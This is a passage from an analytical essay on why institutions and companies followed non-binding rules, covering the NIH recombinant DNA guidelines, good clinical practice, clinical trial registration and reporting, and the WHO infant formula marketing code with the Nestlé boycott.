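The original drafters had also consulted too few experts on infectious disease. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 brought together evidence that the K-12 strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, lowered the containment for others and returned more responsibility to the institutions. NIH also added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. In January 1980 it reduced physical containment for some experiments with K-12, which scientists used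 in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). From then on, compliance was much less of a burden for most laboratories than it had been in 1976.

The guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research funded by NIH, as well as any other recombinant DNA research at institutions that NIH supported. Other federal research agencies agreed in 1976 to apply them to their own grants. A private firm that took no federal money had no duty to follow them.

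Other countries set up their own bodies. Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group started with minimum rules and developed them case by case, whereas the Americans wrote a long code. Australia's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee was responsible for the guidelines on small-scale work that the government issued in December 1989 (Thorley, *A Survey of Biotechnology Regulations Applied to Contained Use*).

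### Breaches in universities

The first well-known breach came within about a year. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists at the University of California had admitted breaking the rules in a celebrated experiment that put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. Other scientists had begun to wonder how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking considerably longer. Their suspicion is indirect evidence that the guidelines had an effect, because people in the field expected compliance to slow the work.

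A professor at Harvard Medical School missed the deadline for filing his memorandum of understanding, and NIH barred him from spending his grant on recombinant DNA. NIH noticed the missing document only after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked it to look into his research.

In May 1979 Martin Cline, head of the division of blood diseases and cancer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked a UCLA committee to approve an experimental gene treatment for patients with sickle cell disease. A year later the committee still had not decided, and in the summer of 1980 Cline treated two women, one in Israel and one in Italy. An Israeli committee had approved a version of his plan without recombinant DNA, after asking UCLA and NIH whether the work fell under the guidelines. Cline used recombinant genes anyway, because he thought they were more likely to work and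 added no risk. He told the Israeli doctors by telephone after he had returned home.

UCLA asked him to step down temporarily as division chief, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). NIH withheld $162,283 in further funding for a grant that paid for his gene transfer experiments in mice, and placed conditions on his other grants. He would need advance approval from both the local biosafety committee and NIH for any future project that fell under the guidelines. He appealed, arguing among other things that UCLA's review had been slow and lacked expertise. In August 1982 the Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*.

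The case is weaker evidence for the power of guidelines than it looks, because Cline had also violated binding federal regulations on human subjects and NIH might have punished him for that alone. Still, the Board treated the guidelines as rules with their own consequences and named them among the sources of NIH's authority to cut funding. Cline had paid for part of the work with non-federal money, but this did not help him because UCLA sponsored the experiments and received NIH grants. If a company without NIH grants had done the same, NIH would have had no funds to withhold.

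### What private firms did

NIH could only invite private companies to cooperate. Under its voluntary compliance programme, a firm could register its own biosafety committee with NIH and submit projects for review as a university would. The government also considered rewarding firms that complied. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that no statute allowed the government to impose the guidelines on a private laboratory, but that it could process patent applications faster for firms that certified full or partial compliance.

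Firms were cautious about submitting projects because they wanted to protect trade secrets. The advisory committee discussed proposals in open session, and Fredrickson conceded that NIH had only a limited ability to protect the proprietary data it received. University scientists usually want to publish anyway, but a company that reveals which gene it is working on may be helping a competitor.

The best figures come from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. In May 1987 it sent a questionnaire to the heads of all 312 registered biosafety committees, public and private, and 261 replied. According to GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987), only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee. The companies that had registered one typically followed the guidelines more closely than public institutions, especially on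 training, health monitoring and stricter containment. For example, 73% of the private committees had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% of the public ones.

The private figure of 73% covers only firms that chose to register, which were probably the more careful ones. If half of all firms registered, registered firms with an emergency plan made up 0.5 × 73% = 36.5% of the industry. The share for the whole industry could be anywhere from 36.5%, if no unregistered firm had a plan, to 86.5%, if all of them did. The public figure of 41% falls inside that range, so the survey doesn't show whether companies as a whole did better or worse than universities.

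The same problem affects the survey's evidence on trade secrets. Committees were supposed to include members from outside the institution, and 92% of the heads did not agree that these outsiders threatened proprietary information. But that percentage combines universities with companies, and the firms most worried about secrecy had good reason not to register. The answers were also self-reported, and an emergency plan on file does not prove that staff follow it.

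### Cambridge makes the guidelines binding

By then, the guidelines had become law for firms in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory alarmed residents, and the city set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The city council enacted almost all of the board's recommendations in an ordinance in February 1977.

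The ordinance required institutions to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train all laboratory staff. As the National Library of Medicine notes, the city also required institutional committees to include a representative of the laboratory technicians, who would be among the first people exposed in an accident.

In 1980 Biogen, a genetic engineering company, announced plans for a plant in Cambridge. The city's existing ordinance already required it to follow the NIH guidelines, as The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported, but some councillors thought that rules written for university research were not enough for commercial manufacturing. A second ordinance in 1981, aimed mainly at private manufacturers, provided for annual inspections of large-scale plants, health checks for employees and advance warning of riskier research. Biogen officials had said they would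 be happy to abide by the NIH guidelines, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Their statement is poor evidence of voluntary compliance, because the company could not legally have operated in Cambridge without following the guidelines.

Despite the local rules, Biogen opened its first American facility in Cambridge in 1983, and eight other cities and two states eventually passed laws on DNA research, according to Cambridge Day. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler explains that left-wing activists and populist mayors called for the first local rules, but the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council and property developers later asked other towns for similar ones. Companies choosing a site presumably preferred known requirements to a public fight over each new building, much as drug companies later asked for legal certainty about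 access to genetic resources.

A 1993 version of the Cambridge law, reprinted in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), requires "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines and any later amendments. NIH's revisions therefore change what the law requires of firms in Cambridge, even though NIH cannot enforce the guidelines against private firms.

### Self-restraint or outside pressure

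Some accounts treat this history as proof that scientists can restrain themselves and that industry will follow. The moratorium is good evidence for the claim about scientists. Berg postponed his experiment three years before the open letter, and Curtiss stopped his before NIH had a rule on the subject or Congress had a bill.

But voluntary promises among the same scientists did not always hold. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, persuaded his superiors to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that some of them broke it. Unlike the moratorium, which was short and public, those agreements were private and had no time limit to make them easier to bear. Rivals also had good reason to notice any result that the moratorium forbade.

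After 1976, NIH's power as a funder better explains what universities did. Scientists complained about the delays, but they waited for approvals and asked for expensive containment laboratories, and NIH punished some who did not comply as a warning to others. NIH still depended on other people to discover breaches. Competitors were suspicious of the rat insulin work, and a campaign group prompted the Harvard inquiry.

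Members of Congress added to the pressure by introducing 12 bills on recombinant DNA in the 1977–78 session. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* informed universities that the Carter administration's bill would make researchers register projects before starting them, whether the funding was public or private. Scientific organisations lobbied hard against the bills, legislators lost interest, and none passed. The guidelines probably helped the bills' opponents, who could argue that a working system was already in place.

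The bills also gave firms a reason to cooperate in those years, but they explain less well why half the industry had a registered committee in 1987, almost a decade after the threat of legislation had faded. If fear of legislation had been the main motive, registrations should have dropped after 1978, but there is no yearly count of firms to show whether they did. Other pressures remained, including local ordinances that bound some companies directly. In late 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had also taken steps to have the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research, and a company that hoped to sell a drug could not ignore the agency whose approval it needed.

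By the 1980s, firms could also comply without giving up much. The guidelines had come to exempt much of the research, and many scientists thought that recombinant DNA carried little risk compared with hazardous chemicals or infectious diseases. GAO called the safety record of institutions and companies exemplary, but cautioned that this did not necessarily reflect how well the committees had done their job, since the work may never have been very dangerous.

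University scientists observed the 1974 pause out of self-restraint, and grant conditions explain most of their compliance over the following decade. For companies, there is too little evidence to separate the effect of the guidelines from the effects of local law, the drug regulator and falling costs. Nobody appears to have compared similar firms inside and outside the towns with ordinances, which would have been the most natural test.

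### From the OECD's recommendation to European law

The early guidelines dealt mainly with laboratory work, but companies, more than universities, needed rules for large-scale production. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took up the issue in the 1980s. About eighty experts from government, science and industry worked on its report for three years, according to *Activities of the OECD group of national experts on safety in biotechnology* (Ilnicka-Olejniczak, 1993). The report appeared in 1986 and became known as the Blue Book.

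The OECD's accompanying *Recommendation of the Council* was addressed to governments and was not binding. It stated that the vast majority of industrial uses would involve low-risk organisms, for which a factory needed only minimal containment and good industrial large-scale practice. For organisms meant for farms or the open environment, it advised moving in stages from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to small field trials and finally to large ones.

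One of the OECD's stated reasons for wanting common safety principles was to keep differing national rules from becoming trade barriers. Biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide* says the OECD also wanted national rules to protect industrial secrecy. Companies had little reason to resist the Recommendation, and many fermentation plants may already have met its standard for low-risk organisms. Its influence on governments is easier to trace than its effect on companies, because much of the national guidance and legislation that followed included its principles.

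In April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, one on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms and one on the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. Member states had to write both into national law. A company would then have to notify a public authority before first using a laboratory or factory for contained work, and obtain consent before a field trial, even if it had never received a research grant.

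## Clinical trial rules: good clinical practice and public registration

The NIH could do little to a company that took no federal money, but every drug company depends on regulators and medical journals. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and doctors are more likely to prescribe the drug if a respected journal has published the evidence. Both used this dependence to spread two non-binding rules for clinical trials, the studies that test treatments on people. Good clinical practice is a standard for running trials and recording their data. Registration means describing a trial in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins.

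### How good clinical practice became a condition of approval

In 1990 drug regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common technical guidelines for developing medicines. In 1996 it issued E6, its guideline on good clinical practice. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, says on its page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* that the guideline covers the design, conduct, recording and reporting of trials.

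E6 divides the work between the sponsor, usually the company that pays for the trial, and the investigators, the doctors who run it in hospitals. An ethics committee should approve the trial before it starts, and each patient should give informed consent. Investigators should follow the trial's written plan and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened to each patient. The sponsor should check their work during the trial.

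The guideline has no legal force in the United States. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the current version on 9 September 2025, Bieze (2025) noted in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* that FDA guidance sets out the agency's expectations but creates no enforceable duties. A company may run its trials differently and try to persuade the FDA that the data are sound. Few companies have a reason to try, because they would have to defend every departure from E6 to the agency that recommended it and would risk their drug's approval.

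Suppose a company tests a blood pressure drug in Poland, Brazil and Japan and then applies to sell it in the United States. Under American regulations, the FDA accepts a foreign trial that it did not oversee from the start only if the trial followed good clinical practice and the agency can inspect the data. The regulation defines good clinical practice broadly, and the non-binding E6 guideline supplies most of the detail, so the regulation gives E6 practical force.

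To check compliance, the FDA sends inspectors to a few of the hospitals. They compare the figures in the company's application with the patients' original medical records. They also check that consent forms are dated before the first test, and look for side effects that the doctors never reported to the sponsor. If the inspectors find invented or unreliable data, the agency can disregard that hospital's results. The remaining data may be too weak to support approval, and the company may have to repeat the trial while its patent runs down.

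Inspectors visit only a sample of hospitals, but the company doesn't know in advance which ones. Keeping careful records at all 60 costs far less than a failed application. Companies therefore write good clinical practice into their contracts with hospitals and with the firms that run trials for them, which extends the standard to people who never deal with the regulator.

European law has gone further than American law. Since 2004 it has required trials in the European Union to follow the principles of good clinical practice, which makes the guideline partly binding there. ICH also requires national regulators to implement E6 and two guidelines on drug quality before they can become members, as SBE News (2025) explained when Nigeria's regulator joined. By June 2026 ICH had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical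 Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

ICH published the main parts of the current version, E6(R3), in January 2025 (Kim and Livornese, 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*), and they took effect in the European Union that July. A second annex takes effect there on 15 January 2027 and covers newer kinds of trial, such as those that follow patients at home or use data from ordinary medical care.

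### Why companies wanted a common standard

Before regulators agreed on common requirements, one country could reject a trial that met another country's standards. The company then had to repeat the trial, enrolling more patients in an experiment whose answer was already known. E6 gave regulators a basis for accepting one another's trials.

In a hypothetical case where a large trial costs $50 million and three regulators each require their own trial, a company pays $150 million. If a common standard raises the cost of a trial to $60 million but all three regulators accept a single trial, the company saves $90 million.

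As with a technical standard, then, each company gained from E6 by doing what the others did. The guideline's effect is also hard to separate from what companies were already doing in 1996. Regulators in all three regions already had rules on good clinical practice, so large companies probably met much of the new standard from the start. Because the guideline applied to every company that wanted approval in those markets, there is no obvious comparison group.

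Good clinical practice also did little to help doctors and patients learn about trials that had gone badly. A regulator might see every trial of a drug in a company's application, while doctors saw only those the company chose to publish.

### How unpublished trials mislead

Suppose a company runs five equally large trials of a drug that has no effect. By chance, patients on the drug do 6 points better than patients on placebo in one trial, 1 point better in another, the same in a third, and 2 and 5 points worse in the last two. The average difference across all five trials is zero. If the company publishes only the two favourable trials, a doctor who reads both articles will calculate an average benefit of 3.5 points, even though each article is accurate.

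A company can also mislead doctors with a single trial if it measures many outcomes and reports the best one. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of mistaking a chance difference between two groups for a real one. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will appear to show an effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers guard against this by naming a primary outcome, the main result the trial is meant to test, before they see the data. Readers can check that the researchers kept to this choice only if it was recorded publicly.

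The best-known case of selective publication involved the antidepressant paroxetine. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* recounts how SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, concealed results showing that the drug did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts. Selective publication also wrongs the people who take part in trials. Zarin, Ide and colleagues point out in *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials* that volunteers consent on the understanding that the study will add to medical knowledge.

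A public register gives outsiders a list of trials, so they can look for each trial's results and ask about any that are missing.

### The journals' deadline

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group whose members include the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In September 2004 it announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling on or after 1 July 2005, while trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register (Ripple, Tse and Zarin, *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded*, 2005).

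The editors had no authority over drug companies, and the policy formally covered only their own journals (12 in 2007), but scores of other journals adopted it. In *Clinical trial registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), a review of the policy, the editors acknowledged that researchers and sponsors had objected that registration would be a burden and would stifle competition.

The rule worked on companies mainly because it requires them to register a trial before enrolling the first patient, when they don't yet know how the trial will end. If the drug succeeds, the company will want an article in a leading journal, which its sales staff can show to doctors, but by then it is too late to comply. So it has to register every trial that might succeed, which at that stage means almost every trial. The university doctors who recruit the patients also have reason to insist on registration,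 because they need publications for their careers.

Registering costs little apart from what it reveals to competitors. And an editor can check for a registration number in seconds, without any inspectors.

### Registrations in the summer of 2005

Most of the trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine had opened in 2000. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, by library staff Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), compared the register's contents before and after the deadline. The number of registered studies rose from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73%.

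The growth was very uneven. For interventional trials, in which researchers assign a treatment instead of only observing patients, Zarin and colleagues give these figures:

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | +13% |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | +129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | about 18 times as many |

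Federal agencies already accounted for most of the register, so they had little left to do before the deadline, while companies and universities had much more. The number of companies with at least one registered trial rose from 328 to 575, and by October these included all of the 20 largest drug companies by US sales.

The timing also suggests that the journals caused the increase. An article that Ripple and colleagues posted on 8 August put the register at nearly 13,900 studies, roughly 750 more than on 20 May, eleven weeks earlier. Over the next nine weeks, to 11 October, the register grew by about 8,800 studies. Weekly registrations peaked around 13 September. A slow change in attitudes would not produce such a sudden increase, although another one-off pressure with the same deadline could.

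Part of the peak was a backlog of trials already under way, but registrations stayed above their old level afterwards. According to Laine and colleagues, by April 2007 the register held more than 40,000 trials and was gaining over 200 a week, about three times the pace of early summer 2005.

None of these figures is a compliance rate. Zarin and colleagues could not calculate one because nobody knew how many trials were taking place in total. Nobody could count the trials that sponsors neither registered nor published.

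### What the entries contained

A company could register a trial without revealing which drug it was testing, because the register accepted phrases such as "investigational drug" where the treatment's name was required. The share of companies' drug trials with such vague entries fell from 10% in May 2005 to 2% in October. All the vague entries came from Merck, GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Lilly.

Much of this drop in the share of vague names came from the many new trials. Companies registered 2,389 new drug trials over the summer, only 15 of them with vague names. Even if nobody had corrected any old entries, the share would have fallen from 9.8% (198 of 2,026) to 4.8% (213 of 4,415). Companies corrected 129 old entries, but 119 of those were Merck's, and in 25 cases Merck added only an internal serial number.

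The same four companies' new entries are better evidence of changed behaviour. In May, 198 of their 407 registered drug trials (49%) had vague names. Of the 540 trials they added over the summer, 15 (3%) did.

Companies were less open about the primary outcome. The editors required this information, but companies could leave the field blank in the register. They filled it in for 76% of the interventional trials they registered that summer. Pfizer did so for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for only 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues also graded 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies. Only 31% named both a specific measure and when researchers would take it. Another 17% were as vague as "clinical response", so a company could choose a convenient measure later.

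The editors had warned that they would treat an entry with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) tested whether they enforced this. It examined 152 randomised trials that ICMJE journals had published between September 2005 and April 2008, fewer than half of them with industry sponsors. At registration, 59 of the trials (38.8%) had nothing in the field for the primary outcome. In 48 of these cases the outcome was elsewhere in the record, usually in a long free-text description, where a careful reader could find it but a computer search of the proper field would miss it. The other 11 records lacked it completely.

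Researchers had edited 123 of the 152 records before publication, and 31 of those had major changes. In 20 records they added a new primary outcome, and in one they deleted an existing outcome. Some of these edits may have been innocent, such as filling in a blank field, but adding an outcome after seeing the data defeats the purpose of registration. When Huić and colleagues compared the register with the published articles, the primary outcome differed in 59 trials, or 38.8%. The same number had blank fields at the start. The count of differences includes trials that still had no outcome in the proper place in the register, so it overestimates deliberate switching.

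Trials that registered on time, before recruiting anyone, had worse records in some ways. Of these 31 trials, 24 had at least one missing item, compared with 57 of the 118 that registered late. The early registrants also made major changes far more often, probably because researchers who register late already know the details of their trial and can enter them correctly the first time. Late registration offers less protection, however, because the record doesn't show earlier changes of plan.

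The editors thus strictly required a registration number but were lax about checking the registry entry itself. Comparing an entry with a manuscript takes time and some expertise, and a journal that rejected every mismatch would have lost many important papers. Outsiders could do the checking instead, because ClinicalTrials.gov has kept every earlier version of a record public since October 2006. Huić and colleagues used that archive for their study.

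### A lawsuit, an industry promise and pending bills

Drug companies had reason to fear lawsuits as well as pressure from the journals. In June 2004, three months before the editors' statement, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud, accusing it of hiding unfavourable trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents. The company settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

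Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to have driven the registrations. After its settlement, GlaxoSmithKline should have been among the most careful companies, yet in October 2005 the names of the treatments were still vague in 48 of its 232 registered drug trials, a much higher share than at Merck or Pfizer. The settlement concerned results, so the company may have seen registration as a separate matter. But a suit against a drug company can't explain why universities registered thousands of trials a year later. The suit may have mattered indirectly, by creating the scandal in which the editors acted. Zarin and colleagues say demand for trial information had grown partly because of public concern about paroxetine and about Vioxx, a Merck painkiller.

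In January 2005, drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States and their international federation also published a joint position encouraging companies to register trials at ClinicalTrials.gov. This was four months after the editors' announcement and may have been a response to it, much as BIO's bioprospecting guidelines followed the decision to negotiate a treaty. A company that followed its association would have registered in the same months as one that wanted to publish, so registration dates can't distinguish the two motives. Some of the credit for companies' registrations could therefore belong to the associations.

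Law is a third possible explanation. Since 1997, a US statute had required companies to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions if the trials were run under an investigational new drug application, the FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug on people. In February and June 2005, members of Congress introduced bills to extend mandatory registration. The bills gave companies reason to prepare, but they had not passed and did not include a September deadline.

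Trials outside the 1997 law are a useful test because no American law required companies to register them. Companies had registered only 77 studies without an investigational new drug application by May 2005, and 1,348 by October 2005. The May figure is low partly because the register accepted only federally funded trials and trials under such an application until October 2004, but companies then had seven months to register the others.

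The number of registered studies with an application also rose, from 2,010 to 3,516. Some must have been trials that the law had covered for years. If so, a non-binding rule from journal editors led companies to comply with a law that the government had not managed to enforce.

Japanese universities provide another test, because American bills and a New York lawsuit put little pressure on them. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* counted academic trials in a Japanese register that opened in June 2005. Registrations peaked at 112 in September 2005, then stayed below 40 a month until May 2008. Of these explanations, only the journals' deadline fits the Japanese peak, and it is also by far the best explanation for the American universities. For companies, it was probably the main cause, with the associations and fear of legislation also contributing.

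### Results, which the journals did not control

The editors' power weakened once a trial was over. A company that knows its drug failed may not want to publish an article, and journals can only refuse papers that are submitted to them. Till Bruckner, a campaigner for trial transparency, asked The Good Men Project's reporter why a company would want to publish evidence that its medicines are less safe or effective than people thought. Some results also go unpublished through neglect, for example when a company stops investing in a drug and the staff move on.

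For a time, researchers had a reason not to post results in public registers. Most journals publish only new findings, and researchers worried that editors would treat a posted summary as an earlier publication. In 2007 Laine and colleagues promised that ICMJE journals would not do so if the summary was a table or an abstract of fewer than 500 words, but warned that editors might object to anything more detailed. They also suggested that whoever wanted results made public should require an abstract within 24 months of the end of data collection if no article had appeared, since the journals could not impose this requirement themselves.

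Research funders could have done so for trials they paid for, as the NIH had done for recombinant DNA, but only the government could do so for trials that companies financed themselves.

### The US law of 2007

Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act in September 2007. The law required sponsors to register many more kinds of trial, which turned part of the editors' policy into binding law, and to post results. Under the act and the FDA's 2016 rule, a sponsor must submit results within one year of the trial's primary completion date, which is roughly when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. This duty applies regardless of whether the results are good or the product reaches the market, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

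The law covers fewer trials than the journals' policy. It applies to a little less than a quarter of all clinical trials, according to a 2021 estimate cited by The Good Men Project. The register added a results database in 2008, as *The ClinicalTrials.gov results database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) describes, but the rules remained unclear for years. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, dates the law's practical start to January 2018.

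In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the law. Sponsors had submitted results within the one-year deadline for 41% of them, and by the time of the study for 64%. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, even though companies have more obvious reasons to hide a failure. One likely explanation is that large companies have staff to meet reporting deadlines, while a university may leave the task to the doctor who ran the trial.

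In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the register, compared with 36% in the earlier Lancet study. The two studies selected trials in different ways, so the apparent improvement of about 6 points may not be real. The FDA's figure also leaves out trials that reported late, even those that were three years late. As many as 59% of trials missed the deadline in an analysis that The Good Men Project cites without naming it, which matches the figures of DeVito and colleagues.

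The FDA can fine a violator up to $10,000 a day until it corrects the violation, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. Before issuing a formal notice of noncompliance or seeking a fine, the agency must send a pre-notice inviting the sponsor to correct the problem, then review the record again to decide whether a violation exists, as FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* explains. The FDA issued its first formal notice in April 2021, CITI Program reports, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The Good Men Project counted eight notices since 2017 and no fines.

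A sponsor that broke the law was therefore very unlikely to be penalized, while one that ignored the journals' policy risked losing an article in a leading journal and could not fix the mistake later. Enforcement took the editors almost no effort because researchers supplied their registration numbers, whereas the FDA had to search a huge register for overdue trials and work out which ones the law covered.

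The law still had some effect. Before 2008 ClinicalTrials.gov had nowhere to post results, and in 2026 roughly 70% of the trials that probably fell under the law had results there. Some sponsors might have posted summaries voluntarily, but few had reason to do the extra work for a drug that had failed. Without penalties, the law seems to have prompted sponsors to post results if they were willing and organised enough to obey it. It had much less effect on trials that sponsors wanted to hide or had forgotten, whose absence is most likely to distort the evidence.

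European sponsors have a similar record. EU law also gives them a year to post results, but they did so on time for only 49.6% of trials in the new EU register, according to an analysis that Bruckner co-wrote. Pharmvestnik's *В Европе результаты половины КИ публикуют с нарушением правил раскрытия информации* reports that complete results were available for 42%. Some sponsors had uploaded blank or purely technical documents, apparently so that the register would show a file before the deadline. A regulator that checks only whether a file exists would record these sponsors as compliant, much as journal editors accepted registration numbers for incomplete entries.

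On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not passed the register's quality review. It asked them to comply voluntarily with what was already a legal duty. Bruckner's organisation, TranspariMED, predicted that the messages would prompt the reporting of hundreds of missing results, because reminders from European regulators had often worked. Bruckner has campaigned for such reminders, and his statement gave no figures for how much reporting had risen in Europe.

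The FDA has also taken formal action in a few cases. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The agency had said in earlier guidance that it would look for reporting violations during its clinical trial inspections, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*. These inspections also check good clinical practice, and companies already prepare for them because a drug's approval may depend on the outcome.

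## Marketing codes for infant formula and medicines

A drug company that ignored the journal editors' rule risked having its article rejected by a leading journal. Makers of infant formula faced no comparable penalty for ignoring the marketing code that the World Health Organization (WHO) issued in 1981. They sold mostly to parents, and few governments restricted their advertising. Without a law, their main reason to follow the code was to protect their reputation.

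### What the 1981 Code forbids

Breast-milk substitutes are foods, mainly infant formula, that companies sell to replace some or all of a baby's breast milk. Marketing matters more for them than for most foods because a mother who stops breastfeeding for a few weeks may find it hard to start again, so one free tin can lead to months of purchases. In the 1970s, many families in poor countries mixed the powder with unsafe water or diluted it too much to make it last, and babies fell ill.

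Under WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (1981), companies should not advertise breast-milk substitutes, feeding bottles or teats to the public, or give mothers free samples of them. *What could infant and young child nutrition learn from sweatshops?* lists further bans in the Code on gifts to health workers, free or cheap supplies to the health system, and company-paid nurses who advise new mothers. Companies may still give health workers technical information if it is factual and scientific.

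Most of these rules are precise, much more so than the Bonn Guidelines on sharing benefits. For example, whether a mother received a free tin of formula is a clear matter of fact. But some breaches are far easier to see than others. Anyone can photograph a poster in a pharmacy, while only the doctor and the sales representative may know about a gift.

Most disputes about the Code come from two of its provisions. One is that governments should put the Code into effect in a way that suits their own legal systems. The other is that manufacturers should make sure their conduct conforms to the Code, regardless of any other measures taken to implement it.

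### Why WHO chose a recommendation

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, can adopt non-binding recommendations or, on certain subjects, regulations that bind every member that does not opt out. In January 1981 WHO's Executive Board unanimously proposed that the Assembly adopt the infant formula code as a recommendation. Introducing the draft that May, the Board's representative argued that a unanimous recommendation could have more moral force than a regulation with less support.

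WHO had given up legal force for the code to get every country's agreement, but when countries voted on 21 May 1981, 118 were in favour, three abstained and the United States, home to several large formula companies, voted against. Stephen Joseph, whom EBSCO's *World Health Organization Adopts a Code on Breast-Milk Substitutes* identifies as the senior medical official at the US Agency for International Development, resigned in protest.

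### The Nestlé boycott

In July 1977 the Infant Formula Action Coalition, a Minneapolis group, called on Americans to boycott Nestlé, the Swiss food company. Nestlé did not sell infant formula in the United States at the time, so the boycott targeted its coffee, tea and chocolate. The campaign later spread to other countries.

A boycott of this kind gives a company a reason to change even if the mothers who buy its formula never hear of the dispute. It reduces sales of unrelated products, such as coffee, in countries where customers have time to take up the cause and can easily switch brands. It therefore works only against a company with well-known brands in those countries.

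In 1982 Nestlé told its managers to apply the Code in developing countries and set up the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission. Edmund Muskie, a former American senator and secretary of state, chaired it, and its members included doctors and clergy. When a campaigner reported free samples in a hospital, the commission asked Nestlé for an explanation, decided whether the complaint was justified and published its findings. Nestlé paid for the commission, which could recommend changes but could not fine the company or inspect its competitors.

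The campaigners suspended the boycott in January 1984 and ended it that October. By then Nestlé had agreed to terms on four disputed points: educational materials, warnings on labels, gifts to health workers and free supplies to hospitals.

All formula makers were subject to the same Code, but only Nestlé set up an outside commission, so the boycott explains the commission much better than the Code alone does. The Code still helped by giving campaigners a list of demands that 118 governments had approved and giving Nestlé terms on which the dispute could end. It is harder to say how far Nestlé's conduct in hospitals changed, because there seems to be no survey that used the same method before 1977 and after 1984, or that compared Nestlé with rivals that faced no boycott.

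In October 1988 American campaigners started a new boycott, accusing Nestlé and a competitor of still flooding hospitals with free formula. The Code allowed donations for infants who had to be fed on substitutes, and companies read this exception broadly. The Assembly had tried to close the gap in 1986 by asking hospitals to buy the small amounts they needed through normal channels. Nestlé's commission closed in 1991. The first boycott was therefore better at obtaining an agreement than at keeping free supplies out of hospitals after it ended, although the Code's ambiguous wording makes it hard to tell how far the companies had backslid.

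Hospitals could also refuse free formula. In 1991, WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, launched the Baby-Friendly Hospital Initiative, which certifies hospitals that support breastfeeding and requires them to pay for the formula they use. *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), published by PMNCH, a health partnership hosted by WHO, cites studies of 15,096 newborns in which the initiative raised exclusive breastfeeding at six months by 45%. That increase reflects better care and advice as well as the absence of free formula, so it does not measure what companies did.

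### What the violation surveys found

Campaign groups, the best known of which is the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), have monitored the companies since the early 1980s. *Report warns of continuing violations of code on breast milk substitute marketing* (Mayor, 2004) describes an IBFAN report on 16 baby food companies and 14 makers of bottles and teats, many of which were still breaking the Code. Such reports can prove that a violation occurred, but they can't show how common violations are because volunteers send in the bad examples.

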